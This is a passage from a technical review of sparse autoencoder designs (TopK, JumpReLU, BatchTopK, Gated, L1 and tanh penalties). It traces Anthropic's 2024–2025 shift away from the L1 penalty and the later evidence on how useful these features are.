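They also used the extra loss described earlier for dead features. No term in the loss rewards a smaller activation, so the cause of shrinkage is gone. The L0 is $k$, so it is easy to compare two autoencoders at the same sparsity.

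With 32,768 features, TopK had a lower error than L1 at the same L0 and performed about as well as the Gated design. Its advantage over L1 grew with the number of features. The team also tested how well simple token patterns could identify the tokens on which features fired. The patterns found a share of these tokens more than 1.5 times as large for TopK autoencoders as for ReLU ones, with only slightly more false positives. This suggests that TopK removes many of the weak, accidental activations that a ReLU lets through.

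A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated it is. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to fix only the average number of features per token. TopK also has to partly sort the scores for every token, which takes more computation than comparing each score with a fixed number.

### JumpReLU autoencoders

A ReLU encoder can cause shrinkage even without an L1 penalty, because a single bias controls both the threshold at which a feature turns on and the strength of its activation. Suppose interference from other features raises a feature's score to 1 on some tokens where the feature is absent. The encoder bias has to fall by 1 to keep the feature off on those tokens, but this also lowers the activation by 1 wherever the feature is present.

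JumpReLU gives each feature a separate threshold $\theta_i$. Scores at or below the threshold become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gated autoencoders compute the same function as JumpReLU autoencoders when their two scores share a direction, but they are trained differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty of λ for each active feature, regardless of its strength. With one feature, switching off an activation of size $a$ removes the penalty of λ and adds $a^2$ to the error, so the best threshold is √λ. At λ = 5, the threshold is 2.24, and features of size 10, 3 and 2 get activations of 10, 3 and 0.

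Like any count of active features, this penalty has a slope of zero for almost any single input. Averaged over all inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches the feature off on a slightly larger share of them. The slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}\ \big|\ z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

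where $\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction error and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common scores near the threshold are. The first term in the large brackets is the accuracy lost by switching off activations that are just above the threshold. If it is less than λ, training raises the threshold.

DeepMind's method estimates this slope from a batch using only the scores inside a narrow window around the threshold. It replaces the true slope of zero with an artificial one inside the window, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The sparsity penalty then adjusts only the thresholds, while all the other weights are trained just to reconstruct the input.

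On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features, JumpReLU was more accurate than the Gated design at the same L0. It was at least as accurate as TopK and often slightly better. Five raters judged 405 features and found the three designs similarly interpretable.

JumpReLU has two further settings to choose, the initial threshold and the width of the window. It also doesn't let researchers set the L0 directly, though the same technique works with a penalty on the distance from a target L0. More seriously, the original version can be hard to train. The 2025 post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the L0 barely fell during the first billion tokens or more, and that the method never worked on artificial data. L1 autoencoders, by contrast, tended to "snap" to the correct number of active features on such data for any reasonable λ. TopK lacks this advantage of the L1 penalty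 because researchers have to choose $k$.

### The same vector through three encoders

The methods are easiest to compare when the features don't overlap. Suppose four features each point along one coordinate, there is no decoder bias, and the activation vector is (10, 3, 2, 0.4). The L1 autoencoder has λ = 5 and has learned the ideal encoder bias of −2.5. TopK keeps two features, and JumpReLU has a threshold of 2.24. The table adds two more vectors to show where TopK and JumpReLU differ.

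| Activation vector | L1 with ReLU | TopK, $k$ = 2 | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3, 2, 0.4) | (7.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (10, 3, 0, 0) | (10, 3, 0, 0) |
| (4, 3.5, 3, 1) | (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | (4, 3.5, 0, 0) | (4, 3.5, 3, 0) |
| (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | (7.5, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0.3, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| **Total squared error** | 42.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 |

All three methods have an L0 of 2 on these vectors. On the first vector, the L1 autoencoder selects the same two features as the others, and its extra error comes entirely from shrinkage. On the second, TopK drops a feature of size 3 because two others are stronger. On the third, it keeps a feature of size 0.3 because it must select two.

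*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removes this rigidity by keeping the $nk$ highest activations across a batch of $n$ vectors, so only the average number per vector is fixed. With the three vectors above as a batch, the method keeps the six largest of the twelve values: two from the first vector, three from the second and one from the third, as JumpReLU does.

After training, a feature's activation shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes it a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all features, even when different features need different ones.

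Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and it also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it had a lower error than JumpReLU but did less harm to the language model's predictions only in the sparsest setting, $k$ = 16.

The comparison may be unfair to JumpReLU because all the autoencoders trained on a billion tokens, and *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends at least two billion for the original JumpReLU method. Bussmann and colleagues also did not test interpretability directly, but they expected it to be similar to TopK's because the designs are similar.

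### Features that fire very often

Some of the newer designs also produced features that fire too often, the problem that ended the tanh experiment. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more features firing on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones, and that these features tended to be less interpretable. Anthropic also found more high-frequency features when it tested TopK and Gated autoencoders in June 2024.

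In DeepMind's autoencoders, features that fire on at least a tenth of tokens made up less than 0.06% of the total, or at most 78 out of 131,072. But 78 such features would supply about 8 or more of the active features on an average token. A random sample of features would probably contain none of them. For this reason, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in a 2025 update from DeepMind's team that the average interpretability of randomly sampled features can be misleading. This weakens the evidence from the rating studies above.

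The accuracy of the newer methods may depend on these features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that Gated autoencoders are already close to the best trade-off possible without such features. If so, changing JumpReLU's loss to remove them would also remove much of its lead over Gated autoencoders.

The frequent features seem to reflect something in the language model, not just the way the autoencoder was trained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions these features covered from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer frequent features than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had much less effect.

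Some of these features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant on every token. Others seem to follow the main topic of the current text, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues strengthened the clearest features of this second kind and asked a language model whether the resulting text matched each feature's meaning. The answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples defining that meaning came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

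In most interpretability ratings, a person reads examples from many different texts and would probably find such a feature meaningless. This could explain part of the tanh result. But Sun and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, so nobody has shown that the frequent features Anthropic saw were of this kind.

### What researchers use now

The SAELens library's documentation now marks BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK as state of the art, and lists TopK and Gated autoencoders as legacy designs alongside L1. BatchTopK is popular mainly because it is easy to train and lets researchers choose the L0 in advance. The Matryoshka version also trains smaller sets of its features to reconstruct the input by themselves, which encourages general features as well as specific ones. Anthropic moved to JumpReLU in January 2025, with a tanh penalty in place of L1.

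Papers from 2026 show the same shift. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies how long features stay active across a text, uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder it trains. *VFUSE*, which looks for features related to toxins and viruses, does too. Both switch to a fixed threshold after training. Each also keeps part of the 2023 recipe. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* subtracts the decoder's bias from the input, and *VFUSE* fixes the decoder columns at length one.

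## Why Anthropic kept the L1 penalty through 2024 and then replaced it

By the summer of 2024, other laboratories had published several designs that had lower error than L1 autoencoders at the same L0. Anthropic still used an L1 penalty in work it published that October.

The order of publication partly explains why Anthropic kept the L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues published their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet on May 21, 2024, about a month after Google DeepMind released its paper on Gated autoencoders and about two weeks before OpenAI released its paper on TopK. Anthropic's April update already contained the full L1 recipe and scaling laws fitted to the L1 loss. Switching to the Gated design would have meant refitting those laws and retraining three large autoencoders within weeks, and TopK wasn't public yet. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic preferred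 L1 to either design. Anthropic's choices after June are more informative, because by then the team had tested both designs itself.

### The June 2024 comparison

In June 2024, Anthropic compared its standard L1 autoencoders with Gated and TopK ones. Its tanh experiment in February had improved L0 and loss recovered but made features harder to interpret. The team wanted to know whether it could reproduce the gains other laboratories had reported, and whether the Gated and TopK methods also reduced interpretability.

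Anthropic reproduced the improvements reported for Gated and TopK autoencoders. Both had a clearly lower MSE than L1 autoencoders at the same L0, and they performed about as well as each other. If anything, the comparison favored L1, because the team had put more work into tuning its standard L1 setup. For example, it had not added the loss term that OpenAI used to prevent dead features in TopK autoencoders.

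Anthropic had to change the Gated design to combine it with the penalty weighted by decoder norm. DeepMind's original version froze the decoder in the extra reconstruction term. When Anthropic did the same, the decoder columns kept shrinking while the factor that rescales the magnitude scores kept growing. Unfreezing the decoder fixed this, which fits DeepMind's finding that freezing it in only one of the two terms works badly.

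The designs also differed in how often their features fired. The last column of the table gives a lower bound, calculated from Anthropic's counts, on the share of the L0 that comes from features firing on more than 0.1% of tokens.

| Run | L0 | Features firing on more than 1% of tokens | Features firing on more than 0.1% | Minimum share of L0 from the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k$ = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 | 21% |
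| TopK, $k$ = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 | 17% |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 | 14% |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 | 1% |

Anthropic concluded that TopK and Gated autoencoders both have more dense features than L1 autoencoders. If "dense" means firing on more than 1% of tokens, this is true only of TopK, since the Gated run had slightly fewer dense features than the L1 run. At a threshold of 0.1%, the Gated run had 14 times as many as the L1 run, at nearly the same L0. The L1 autoencoder relied much more on rare features. Features that fire on at most 0.1% of tokens supplied more than half of its L0, even if all its more frequent features fired as often as the table allows.

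Dense features had been the problem with the tanh penalty, so the team examined the densest features in a TopK autoencoder with about 256,000 features and $k$ = 20, trained on an 18-layer model. These did not seem pathological, but in a run with $k$ = 100, dozens of features fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. The team took this mainly as a reason to aim for a lower $k$, which the better trade-off between error and L0 makes practical.

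The lowest L0 values may not be best. In the same update, the team summarized OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, in which individual features were most useful for classifying text when the L0 was between 64 and 128. OpenAI used a different language model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Scoring the features blind

The team then scored 100 features by hand without knowing which run each came from. Each feature got two scores from 1 to 5, one for how consistently it fired on a single pattern and one for how complex that pattern was. A feature for an opening parenthesis would get a 1 for complexity, and one for "feelings of togetherness" would get a 5. The team found no discernible difference between the runs.

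A sample this small could have revealed only a large difference. If each of four runs supplied 25 of the 100 features and the scores had a standard deviation of one point, two runs' average scores would have to differ by more than about 0.55 points to be distinguishable from chance. Anthropic added that its error bars were probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible features could change the average a lot.

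The raters also didn't see the weakest activations, because Gated and TopK autoencoders have recognizably different patterns there, which would have revealed the design. But the designs should differ most in their weak activations, so the test supports only the claim that strong activations are about equally interpretable.

In a second test, a language model explained 200 to 250 features from each of four runs, then used the explanations to predict the features' activations. A Gated autoencoder with λ = 5 and a TopK autoencoder with $k$ = 20 scored as well as an L1 autoencoder with λ = 10, which had a much higher reconstruction error. The team considered this consistent with an improvement in interpretability, but noted that the features might be easier to predict simply because they had fewer weak activations.

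After these tests, Anthropic called Gated and TopK "strong alternatives to standard SAEs with little downside risk". It also partly withdrew its concern about the tanh penalty, writing that the dense features it produced "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in very sparse autoencoders with many features.

### The August 2024 evaluations

Two months later, Anthropic published two automated tests of interpretability and used them to compare six designs. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

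The contrastive test starts from a list of about 100 concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, Claude writes one sentence that involves it and another that is as similar as possible without it. The researchers look for features that fire on only one of the two sentences. They then show Claude examples of text that activate such a feature, and Claude predicts which sentence activated it. The test catches features that are less general than they look, such as a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

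In the sort test, Claude sees the strongest examples for two features, then one further example, and has to decide which feature that example activates. This measures whether a feature's strongest examples predict what else activates it. The team also wanted to know whether a reader can tell apart the meanings of closely related features.

The autoencoders had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens from a medium-sized model. The team combined its own settings with the main change from each outside paper, rather than replicating the papers exactly. It then compared the designs at several levels of sparsity by plotting each interpretability score against MSE. The alternatives did better than the L1 design, and the differences among the alternatives were too small for the tests to detect.

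This result is compatible with the tie in June, when the Gated and TopK autoencoders matched the scores of an L1 autoencoder that reconstructed its input much less accurately. To reach the same MSE, the L1 autoencoder would need a lower λ and more active features, which would probably make it harder to interpret.

The advantage could still come partly from removing weak activations, which are often hard to explain. Anthropic's comparison included a version of the contrastive test that gives strong activations more weight, which reduces this concern. But both tests measure only whether Claude can predict when a feature fires, not whether the feature helps anyone understand or change what the language model does.

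Anthropic also reported that tanh autoencoders no longer had unusually many dense features, and that their remaining dense features were about as interpretable as those of the other variants. This removed its main published reason for avoiding the tanh penalty. Its best guess was that the April changes to training had fixed the problem, but it ran no ablations to find out which changes were responsible.

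### The October 2024 crosscoders

In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, nevertheless used ReLU and an L1 penalty. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs activation vectors from several layers at once, or from several language models, using one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate decoder column for each layer. If $\mathbf{a}^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^l$ is feature $i$'s column for that layer, the loss is

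$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|\mathbf{a}^l-\hat{\mathbf{a}}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_l\|\mathbf{d}_i^l\|_2$$

The penalty is the same as the April 2024 one, except that it uses the sum of a feature's column lengths across layers instead of the length of a single column. A more obvious generalization would use the length of the vector formed by joining the columns. If a feature with an activation of 1 has columns of length 3 and 4 in two layers, the sum is 7, while the joined vector has length 5. Two separate autoencoders, each with its own feature for one of the layers, would also have a total penalty of 7.

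Summing the lengths therefore keeps the crosscoder's loss on the same scale as the combined loss of separate autoencoders, which Lindsey and colleagues wanted so they could compare the two. The sum also doesn't reward merging features from different layers just to lower the penalty, so it suits a search for layer-specific features. Although the joined version gives a better trade-off between MSE and the total L0 across layers, the team used the sum in all its experiments for these two advantages.

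The researchers needed a common loss to compare a crosscoder with separate autoencoders. They trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, along with 18 separate autoencoders, and used the L1 loss to find the best number of features for each compute budget. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But at large budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

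A TopK version of this experiment would need a different way to match sparsity, because a crosscoder feature active in all 18 layers counts once toward $k$, while separate autoencoders could need 18 active features to represent the same thing.

### Weighing the reasons for keeping L1

Anthropic did not give a general explanation for staying with L1, and Lindsey and colleagues don't explain why they chose their penalty over the newer designs. Anthropic's team recorded some relevant doubts in its updates, but other possible reasons have to be inferred from what the team did.

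The team's best-documented doubt was whether better scores meant better features. In February, an experiment with tanh had produced better scores but worse features, and in June the team cited it as a reason to check TopK carefully. The team also warned in June that correcting shrinkage could lower the MSE without changing the features. In August, Anthropic wrote that the new designs might have a better L0 only because they optimize it more directly than L1 does.

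The team also thought that no available test measured what it cared about most, which was whether autoencoders helped to debug language models, steer them or find circuits (the steps by which a model computes something). The June update describes an outside test by Makelov and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small for a task in which the model identifies which of two people received an object. Dictionaries built with labeled examples of the relevant attributes met all the test's criteria, while sparse autoencoders fell short. Changing the penalty is less urgent if every design is far from what researchers need.

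These doubts explain why the team was cautious about replacing L1 until August 2024, but not why it still used L1 in October. In August, the alternatives did better in the team's own tests, and the team withdrew its main objection to tanh.

Anthropic may also have kept L1 partly because switching would have taken a lot of work, though it didn't give this as a reason. It had chosen its default λ, learning rates and training lengths using the L1 loss. The April scaling results were similar when the team used L0 instead, so it could have refitted its trends to another objective, but it would have had to repeat many runs. In the June experiment, small Gated and TopK autoencoders worked well without this effort. But a design that works with 260,000 features can still fail with 34 million, and in August the team listed robustness at scale among the properties that might matter more than small differences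 in score.

There is better evidence that Anthropic kept the L1 penalty for comparability. The crosscoder report defends its choice of penalty by comparing it with an ordinary autoencoder's loss. That argument is about how to combine column lengths across layers, but it also shows why a team in the middle of a new line of experiments would want to keep a familiar loss.

Some of the October work may also have started before the August results were ready, though this is a guess without the dates of the runs. That work included many runs at different compute budgets and a crosscoder with a million features, trained on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic most plausibly kept L1 until August because it doubted the alternatives, and for a few months longer because of existing experiments and the need for comparable losses.

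### The January 2025 loss

In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe for autoencoders and crosscoders without an L1 penalty. The encoder uses JumpReLU and stores the logarithm $t_i$ of each feature's threshold, so the threshold itself is $e^{t_i}$ and always positive. For an ordinary autoencoder, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i\text{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i}-f_i\big)\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

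with $c$ = 4 and λ_P = 0.000003. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and the third, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to features that don't fire.

The new penalty has the same form as the tanh penalty of February 2024, but also includes column length. In the earlier notation, $c$ = 4 and λ_S = 10 correspond to $A$ = 40 and $B$ = 4. The table compares the new penalty with the April 2024 penalty. The slope is how strongly each penalty pushes an activation down. Activations in the table include the column length.

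| Activation × column length | L1 penalty, λ = 5 | L1 slope | Tanh penalty, λ_S = 10 | Tanh slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9.99 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The tanh penalty is nearly flat for strong features, so they undergo almost no shrinkage. JumpReLU also removes most of the range in which the penalty is steep. Anthropic starts $t_i$ at 0.1, which makes the initial threshold about 1.1, and the initial decoder columns have a length of about 0.58. At the start of training, any feature that fires therefore has a weighted activation of at least 0.64 and a penalty within about 1% of the maximum. The total penalty is then close to λ_S times the number of active features, the quantity that L1 had been a proxy for since 2023.

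The tanh penalty puts little pressure on active features to weaken, so most of the pressure toward sparsity has to act through the thresholds. As in DeepMind's method, a straight-through estimator gives the thresholds a gradient, here using scores within 1 of the threshold. When a score is just below the threshold, the activation is zero, where the tanh penalty is steepest, so these scores supply most of the gradient that raises the threshold.

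DeepMind's sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds, whereas the gradient of Anthropic's penalty reaches all the weights. Anthropic's penalty can therefore also lower a weakly active feature's score or shorten its decoder column.

The coefficient λ_P can be tiny because the pre-act loss applies to a feature on nearly every token, while the sparsity penalty applies only when the feature fires. With the initial thresholds and column lengths, 131,072 inactive features would together add about 0.25 to the loss, while one active feature would add nearly 10. Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful in reducing dead features.

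The published formula for this term is inconsistent with its name. The formula uses the activation $f_i$, which is already zero for a silent feature, but "pre-act" suggests that the team meant the score before JumpReLU. As published, the term could revive the feature only by lowering its threshold, and it would also shorten the decoder column. If the term used the score before JumpReLU instead, the gradient would also reach the encoder's weights and bias and raise the score directly, much as ghost grads could.

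The update also gives two values for λ_S, first "around 10" and later 20 as a reasonable default. When a feature appears alone, representing it lowers the total loss only if its size is above about 3.2 at λ_S = 10, or 4.5 at λ_S = 20. With the L1 penalty at λ = 5, the threshold was 2.5.

### What Anthropic kept from April 2024

Anthropic changed the loss but kept much of the April recipe, including decoder columns of any length and a penalty weighted by that length. The encoder still didn't subtract the decoder's bias, which started at zero. The team also kept the data scaling, Adam settings, gradient clipping, learning rate decay and use of scaling laws.

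| Part of the recipe | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, weighted by column length | Tanh, weighted by column length |
| Loss term for silent features | None | Pre-act loss |
| Increase in the sparsity coefficient | First 5% of training | All of training |
| Initial encoder biases | Zero | Set from the data |

The batch size, default learning rate and initial weights also changed, as described earlier.

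Anthropic called the new setup an improvement but didn't say why it had dropped L1, and it wrote that it had not extensively ablated its decisions. The August tests are the closest published evidence, since they included a tanh autoencoder with Anthropic's own settings. The many dead features on Claude 3 Sonnet were another reason to revise the training method. But Anthropic credited the pre-act loss and the biases set from data with reducing dead features, which are a different problem from shrinkage, and similar changes might have helped an L1 autoencoder too.

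### Whether the newer designs are more useful

The 2024 comparisons mostly measured error, sparsity and how easily someone could explain a feature. *SAEBench* (2025) combines such measures with tests of what people can do with the features. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognize a concept using only a few features. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features associated with one concept and checks whether other concepts remain intact. The suite also tests whether editing features can remove a spurious correlation, remove specific knowledge from a language model, or change one attribute of something without changing others. The last test uses RAVEL, where a successful edit might change the continent a model associates with Paris but not the language.

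Sparse probing tests can help distinguish better features from more accurate activations. The classifier can rescale each feature's activation and add a constant, so it can largely undo shrinkage. If an autoencoder without an L1 penalty does better on these tests, the improvement probably comes from which features it learned or when they fire.

The suite also measures feature absorption, a problem that can occur with or without L1. A feature for words that begin with a certain letter may fail to fire on a particular word because that word has its own feature, which already encodes the first letter. Matryoshka autoencoders did better on first-letter tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the improvement applies to the properties tested. In experiments with board games, where researchers know the true properties of each position, the results did not distinguish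 Matryoshka autoencoders from other designs.

The same review finds that even the basic comparisons are hard to combine. Tests of Gated and TopK autoencoders differed in how they matched the number of features, measured accuracy, and handled dead features, and they reported conflicting results about dead features. End-to-end training, which changes a different part of the training process, improves sparsity over L1 about as much as Gated autoencoders do, but researchers haven't compared the two under matched conditions or tested whether combining them would give the gains of both.

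*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether sparse autoencoders of any kind are as useful as their scores suggest. It lists findings of poor generalization between tasks, weak results in practical applications, and high sensitivity to settings and starting weights. It also argues that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction, interpretability and sparse probing while missing meaningful structure. Several of these problems were found in designs without an L1 penalty, so removing the penalty is not enough to solve them.

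Comparisons with much simpler methods support the same conclusion. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) revived independent component analysis, a classical method that searches for directions along which the data looks least like a bell curve. It produces at most one component per dimension and has no sparsity penalty. They fitted it to a million activation vectors per layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, whereas each Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion.

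The components were competitive with public sparse autoencoders on *SAEBench*'s sparse probing, and did better on targeted probe perturbation when only a small or medium number of components could be changed. Liu and Han still regard the method as complementary to sparse autoencoders, which can provide a much larger and finer set of features. Cunningham's team found sparse autoencoders more interpretable than this method in 2023, but Liu and Han point out that the team used an unoptimized version of the method.

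Even individual neurons can be useful without a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in openly available models based on both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

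The published evidence supports replacing L1 to get better reconstruction at a given sparsity and, in Anthropic's August tests, features that are somewhat easier to predict. The evidence for better results in practical work is much weaker, and none of it isolates the effect of the penalty on usefulness. A direct test would train L1 and tanh autoencoders on the same activation vectors, with the same number of live features and the same treatment of dead ones, and compare them on practical tasks.

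Anthropic still uses dictionary learning, and a June 2026 update described autoencoders trained on averages over whole conversational turns. In November, however, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year from trying to decompose models fully into interpretable components toward research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
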